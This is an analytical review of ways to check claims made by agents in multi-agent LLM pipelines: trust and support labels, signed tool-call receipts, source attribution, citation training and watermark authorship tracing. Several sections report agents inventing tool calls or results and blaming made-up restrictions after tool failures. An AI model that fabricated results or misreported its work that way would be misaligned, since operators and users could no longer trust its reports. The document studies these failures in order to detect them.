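Correct information can also be labeled untrusted. For example, an anonymous web page with the correct train times stays untrusted however many timetables agree with it. Signatures don't resolve this mismatch between label and accuracy because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, authenticating a document establishes its origin but not whether it is safe or correct.

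The labels still serve their purpose of limiting outside influence well. They can also narrow down the cause of an error. If every input behind a wrong refund was labeled trusted and the labels were accurate, the investigator can concentrate on the company's own data and the model's reasoning.

### Marking claims as unverified until checked

A natural extension is a second label for support status, with "checked" ranked below "unchecked". These labels would combine as before, so a conclusion that relied on one unchecked claim would be unchecked. A model's output takes the highest integrity label among its inputs, but its support label would start as "unchecked" even if all its inputs had been checked, because the model could have misread them. Only a successful check would lower the support label.

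In the refund example, the first agent's note would then be labelled unchecked, no matter who had written in the thread. The label would have to stay with the claim when the claim was stored or summarised, as in *MemLineage*. The policy would block the refund in all three columns of the table until an agent looked up the plan.

The software would need to know which text came from a model, including text inside tool results. It would have to divide that text into claims, because checking a customer's plan doesn't verify the date they joined. It would also need a way to raise a value's trust after a check without letting the model manipulate the process. Chinaei leaves this last problem open, but suggests that permission to raise trust should apply to a specific value and leave an auditable record.

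Working out which claims an action depends on may be even harder. A $200 refund depends on the customer having the enterprise plan, but the refund request doesn't include the plan. A developer would have to write this dependency into the policy, or the software would have to infer it from the model's reasoning, which may leave it out.

Enforcing support labels could severely reduce the number of tasks a pipeline completes. In FIDES's tests, checks halved the basic planner's completion rate even though only some of the data was untrusted. With support labels, every summary, plan and tool argument written by a model would start as unchecked, so a strict policy would block nearly everything at first. A usable policy would require checks only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. If there is a 30% chance that the customer isn't on the enterprise plan, paying a $200 refund without checking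 has an expected loss of $60, which easily justifies a database lookup. The lookup probably isn't justified if the only risk is naming the wrong plan in a greeting.

Some claims also cannot be checked against a database. If the agent concludes that a customer is likely to cancel, a second model could review the reasoning, but it might make the same mistakes. Wrongly approving the claim would do more harm than leaving it unlabeled, because later agents would treat it as checked.

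FIDES and ARM don't label claims in this way, and CaMeL's capabilities record origins and permitted readers. Xie and colleagues' lineage layer comes closest, but it screens messages between agents and doesn't control which tool calls can run. The hedges in Cochinescu's system mark a belief as an inference for the reader but don't block anything.

For refunds, a developer could get most of the benefit without labelling any claims. The payment tool could look up the customer's plan in the billing database and reject the refund if the plan doesn't qualify. A guess about the plan then wouldn't affect the payment, however the agents passed it along. This works for conditions that a developer has thought of and a database records, and each condition needs its own rule.

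## Checking an agent's claims against the record of its tool calls

A payment tool that looks up the customer's plan guards against a wrong refund, but agents make many other claims that no such check covers. An agent may tell a customer or another agent, for example, "The billing database lists this customer as enterprise." Software that logs the agent's tool calls can compare this claim with the log.

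### Four questions about one claim

The claim can go wrong in several ways, so a check has to separate four questions:

1. Did the agent make the call? It may never have queried the database.
2. Did the call return this value? The database may have returned "basic" or an error.
3. Does the value support the sentence? The row may belong to another customer with the same name, or describe an enterprise trial that ended in March.
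4. Is the value true? A clerk may have entered the wrong plan, or another agent may have saved a guess.

If the first three answers are yes, the sentence is true as worded, because it is only about what the database lists, but the refund depends on the fourth answer.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes signed records of tool calls. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) checks which source supports each claim. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to cite a tool result for every sentence. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) identifies, without the logs, which agent wrote a passage.

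| Method | Call made? | Value returned? | Value supports the sentence? | Value true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipts | Yes | Yes, for counts and selected fields | Partly | No |
| ProvenanceGuard | Assumes the log is genuine | Yes | Yes, using models | No |
| TRACER | Yes | Yes | Yes, using a model | No |
| Implicit execution tracing | No | No | No | No |
| Lookup in a second reliable source | No | No | No | Yes |

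Only the last row can be used to answer the fourth question, for example when Claude Opus 5 could look up the correct colour code. Integrity labels can't be used to answer any of the four questions, because they track who could have influenced a value.

### Invented calls and invented results

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined logs from 13 agents using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, agents reported tool results without running any tool.

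The software around the models caused much of this. It let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same output. When it found a line beginning "Final Answer:", it accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the request, so the model had made up a result it never received. Stopping the model after each tool request would prevent this, so the upper figure is weak evidence about agents in general.

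Agents also invent results after real tool calls. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance. They forced the model to call the tool, which always returned something unusable. The main analysis covered 688 questions.

The model responded dishonestly to 14.1% of them. It usually presented a value that the result didn't support, and occasionally blamed an invented restriction, such as not being allowed to access balances. Dishonesty depended heavily on whether the tool reported the failure. No answers were dishonest when the tool returned an error status, but 45.3% were when it returned "ok" with the value redacted.

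These figures include answers that repeated corrupted text, such as "#Zx!!", as though it were the balance, so the share of answers with an invented number may be lower. But a later agent that automatically parsed the corrupted text could still make an error.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) similarly found that fabrication begins when an agent first accepts faulty data, before it retries the call or drifts from its goal. A simple fix is to have the model decide at that point whether it has a usable result. Sethi and colleagues told the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, which cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. Of the 688 answers, 92 improved and one got worse.

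The model writes the status line itself, but the line was accurate at least 99.7% of the time. Software can easily use it to find failed lookups, though a developer who wants to verify that a call took place needs a record from outside the model.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

In Basu's system, the runtime (the software that executes the agent's tool calls) creates a receipt for each call. The receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and selected facts, such as an email's sender. It also contains hashes of the input and output, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes. The runtime then signs part of the receipt with a secret key:

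signature = HMAC(key, identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time)

HMAC is a standard function that produces a code from a message and a key. The model never sees the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen.

Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the published formula includes neither that number nor the extracted facts. Someone with access to a stored receipt could change the recorded count from three to five, and the signature would still be valid. The formula includes the output hash, so software that kept the original output could check it against the hash and recount the results.

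Within a single runtime, a plain log that the model can't edit would catch the same false claims. Signatures become useful when receipts pass through memory stores or other agents that could alter them. But HMAC uses the same key to create and check a signature, so another company that could check the receipts could also forge them. Public-key signatures would avoid this, because checking them doesn't require the secret key. Tamper-evident records still seem uncommon, as Wang and colleagues found little reporting of them in their survey of agent tracing.

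To match claims to receipts, Basu's system tells the model to tag each claim with its type and the receipt that supports it. The software then applies a different check to each main type:

- For a direct result, it verifies the receipt's signature and compares the claimed count and facts with the recorded ones.
- For an inference, it checks that the premises appear in the receipt.
- For a claim that a search found nothing, it checks that the receipt lists no results.
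- For a claim from an outside source, it checks that the agent fetched that source.
- It flags a claim with no evidence as unverifiable.

Models followed the tagging instructions 85% to 92% of the time. The software treats an untagged answer as having no evidence, but it can still detect invented calls and wrong counts. It catches invented calls more reliably than inferences presented as direct results, because a model can mislabel its own guess.

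Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed answers in four languages, two-thirds of which contained a deliberate error.

| Error added to the answer | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Claim that nothing was found, when there were results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

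Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%. But the six types of error are equally common in the benchmark, and their detection rates average only 87%, so either the overall rate or the individual rates must be wrong. Both 91% and 87% are well above the 68% for the best alternative tested, a classifier trained on features of the answers.

The system added about 12 milliseconds per answer and no model calls. For agents whose tool calls the runtime can't record, Basu proposes fetching cited pages again, which adds another 200 to 500 milliseconds.

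It also flagged 4% of correct answers, which would matter more if errors were rarer than in the benchmark. If 50 of 1,000 answers contained an error, the system would flag about 46 of them and 38 correct answers at Basu's overall rates, so nearly half the flags would be false alarms.

Answers marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time. Most of the errors came from tools that had returned wrong data, which checking a receipt doesn't detect. In the refund example, the runtime would issue a valid receipt when the second agent retrieved the first agent's guess from memory.

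If the second agent then wrote that the *billing database* lists the customer as enterprise, it could cite that receipt. The recorded value would match the claim, and Basu's checks for direct results don't compare the tool on the receipt with the source named in the claim.

### Assigning a claim to the right source

ProvenanceGuard checks for this kind of mismatch. It works with agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and it needs the agent's answer and the full output of every tool call. In one of Alvarez and colleagues' examples, an answer cites the patient's chart for the claim that a drug reduced deaths. The finding is in a research abstract, not the chart. A checker that pools all the evidence would accept the sentence, but ProvenanceGuard should reject it.

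It splits the answer into claims and represents each claim and each piece of tool output as a list of numbers. It then averages the lists for each source and picks the source whose average is closest to the claim's list. A second model estimates whether that source implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Software also checks that exact values, such as doses and dates, appear in the source.

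A classifier combines these signals into a probability that the source supports the claim, and the claim passes if the probability is at least 0.65. Finally, the software compares the chosen source with the one the answer names. If any claim fails, the software blocks the whole answer.

In the main claim-level test, which used 361 claims from 40 medical answers, ProvenanceGuard blocked 138 of the 139 claims it should have blocked, but also 67 of the 222 supported claims. It chose the right source for 85.8% of the claims that had one. On a harder test with many similar sources, its source accuracy fell to 50.3%, and to 39.2% where the evidence included the wrong patient's chart on the same topic.

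Alvarez and colleagues also ran it on 281 full answers, of which it blocked 173. Software then tried to repair each blocked answer by rewriting claims, correcting attributions or removing unsupported text. All 173 passed a second check, but in 144 of them the software had replaced whatever it couldn't verify with a cautious response that made no factual claim.

The perfect pass rate was nearly inevitable because the process removes text until the same verifier accepts what remains. The pass rate doesn't show that the repaired answers were accurate or useful. The verifier also blocked nearly a third of supported claims in the smaller test, so some of the 173 answers may have needed no repair.

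A fairer comparison would include a system that withholds the same number of answers at random. Gurram tested a simple monitor this way. The monitor withheld suspicious answers, which reduced the number of wrong answers, but it did no better than random withholding.

### What 50 out of 50 leaves unknown

To test attribution directly, Alvarez and colleagues built 50 answers that each deliberately attributed one fact to the wrong source, either crediting a fact from a patient's record to the literature or the reverse. ProvenanceGuard blocked all 50 and correctly identified each error as a misattribution. With 50 cases, the true detection rate for such errors could plausibly be as low as 93%.

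Blocking every answer would be weak evidence by itself, because the verifier also blocked all 59 answers in the harder benchmark. Identifying the type of error is better evidence, but the test contained only wrong attributions, so it doesn't measure how often the verifier would report the same error for a correct one.

The swaps were also easy to recognise because a patient's record and a research abstract differ in style and subject, and each answer contained one explicit error. The attribution check compares broad families of sources, so it isn't designed to detect when a fact came from another patient's chart. In the refund example, it would catch the false attribution only if the billing database and the memory store were in separate families.

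The frequency of such errors in ordinary use is unknown. Each of the 281 original answers drew on a single family of sources, so this kind of swap was almost impossible. Basu's benchmark has a similar limitation because its errors were artificial. Agents may make subtler mistakes, such as quoting the right number but omitting the date it expired.

### Citations written with the answer

TRACER trains Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model that can read images, to attach a record to every sentence of its answer as it writes. The record identifies the supporting tool call, the relevant part of the result, and whether the sentence quotes that evidence, summarizes it or draws an inference from it.

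The checks cover the first three questions. Software verifies that the records have the right format, and a verifier checks that each cited call took place, that the evidence is genuine, and that it supports the sentence in the stated way. During reinforcement learning, the model's total reward is

*R* = *A* × *V* × (*w*₀ + *w*₁*C*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and *V* is 1 only if every citation is valid. *C* is the share of tool calls that the answer validly cites, and *w*₀ and *w*₁ are fixed weights. If the model makes four calls and validly cites three of them, *C* is 0.75. But one invalid citation makes *V* zero, so the formula gives zero even if the answer is correct.

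| Training of the same model | Correct answers | Sentences traceable to evidence | Tool calls on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of tool use | 70.9% | not measured | 4,949 |
| Examples with citations | 73.6% | 77.5% | 4,034 |
| Examples with citations, then reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 93.6% | 3,486 |

Requiring citations was associated with better answers and fewer tool calls. Yu and colleagues also report that their version of Qwen scored 23.8 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools, but Gemini was not trained on this benchmark, so the comparison with the other versions of Qwen is fairer.

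Reinforcement learning still reached 91.7% traceability without the strict rule about invalid citations, so that rule may not explain most of the improvement. Removing the reward for citing a larger share of calls had a bigger effect, lowering traceability to 87.3%.

Yu and colleagues caution that a valid citation doesn't prove the cited evidence caused the answer. The refund agent could decide that the customer is on the enterprise plan after reading the old note, then find a matching row in the billing database and cite that. The citation would be valid, but the agent might have made the same claim with no row to cite. A developer who assumed the cited row was the reason for the claim would misjudge how the agent behaves when the database is down.

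One way to test whether cited evidence influenced an answer is to remove the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Yu and colleagues did this when selecting their training examples, discarding those in which neither the answer nor the citation changed. The remaining examples are more likely to cite evidence that matters, but this doesn't establish what influenced the trained model's later answers. The test can also reject a good citation when two sources independently support the same sentence.

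### Recovering authorship without logs

All of these checks need a record of the tool calls, which may be lost when someone copies an agent's text into an email or another company's system. Implicit execution tracing puts a hidden mark in the text itself. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the tokens it writes, in a pattern unique to that key. An auditor who holds all the keys can later look for these patterns.

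Let *x* be a number that measures how well a token fits an agent's pattern. The agent's score for a passage of *w* tokens is the average:

score = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*_w) / *w*

The auditor calculates this score for every agent in overlapping windows, usually 64 tokens long, and looks for places where the highest-scoring agent changes. With four to six agents, Nian and colleagues' method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to the same task, reached 74% to 84%. Language models given the text but not the keys reached at most 32%.

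The marks were less successful at helping another model work out which agent had caused a failure. With the agents' names intact, the model identified the right one in 33% to 54% of cases, depending on the procedure. After the researchers removed the names, it identified the right one in 22% to 24% of cases with the marks and at most 4% without them. The rate without marks was so low partly because the transcript called every agent "Agent", which gave the model no name to report.

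Every agent has to mark its text, and Nian and colleagues don't claim to detect forged marks. Rewriting also weakens the signal. Translating text into French and back reduced accuracy by no more than 2.4 points, while translating it into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by between five and six points. These tests gave the auditor the correct boundaries between authors, so the losses could be larger in practice.

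The method identifies which agent worded a passage, which may not be the agent that first made the claim. If the third refund agent rewrites the first agent's guess, the new sentence carries the third agent's mark. The third agent's summary, "Enterprise customer, requests refund", is also far shorter than the 64-token window, so the auditor might not reliably identify even the third agent.

### Whether the checker shares the model's mistakes

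A common objection to using one model to check another is that both may make the same mistake. If a model misreads an expired trial as a current enterprise plan, a second copy may misread it too. A different model from the same developer may not help much, since such models tend to share errors.

Suppose 10% of an agent's claims are wrong, and a checker approves 95% of the correct ones. If it also approves 10% of the wrong ones, the share of approved claims that are wrong is

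(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%

If shared mistakes lead it to approve 60% of the wrong claims, the share rises to 6.6%. The check still helps, but assuming independent errors would understate the remaining risk more than fivefold.

The objection is weak for the first two questions, because ordinary code can look up a call and compare a number with the one the tool returned. It is much stronger for the third, which often requires judgment about meaning. A checker that reads only the evidence can't answer the fourth, whatever model it uses.

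Several of the results above depend on such checkers. In the study of failed tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged answers from a model in its own family. It agreed with a human on 94.4% of the relevant answers in a 30-answer sample, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out blind spots shared by the judge and the tested model. In TRACER, a language model helped select the training data and evaluate the citations, so the trained model may partly have learned to write what that kind of judge accepts.

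Lack of information can be a bigger problem than shared errors. Gurram changed one detail in an agent's first tool call, such as the city in a weather request, and compared 1,085 runs with unchanged runs of the same tasks. A program that recalculated the correct tool results found that the change raised the error rate by 22 points, from 52.4% to 74.5%. A panel of three language models found an increase of only 2.5 points. The panel had compared each answer with a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which didn't contain the correct temperature.

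People given the same limited information as the model made similar mistakes. Three annotators agreed closely, but their majority verdict differed from the program's on 18 of the 85 runs that the program could check. The recalculated results matched the program's verdict in 16 of those cases and the annotators' in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool and had described a plausible result. Using people instead of the model wouldn't have solved this problem, but showing the log to either might have.

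*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* gives some support for this approach. Fabrication fell when a second model compared the agent's work with structured tool outputs and told the agent what to correct. Two model judges agreed less when they classified the agent's behaviour (Cohen's kappa of 0.58) than when they compared answers with known correct values (0.91). A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

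Agreement between judges doesn't rule out shared errors either, because both can accept the same false claim. None of these studies measured how often a checker and the model it checks fail together. Researchers could measure this by giving a checker mistakes from its own model and equally difficult ones from other developers' models, with the same tool log each time. If the checker missed more of its own model's mistakes, the difference would show how much a developer could gain by using a checker from another company.
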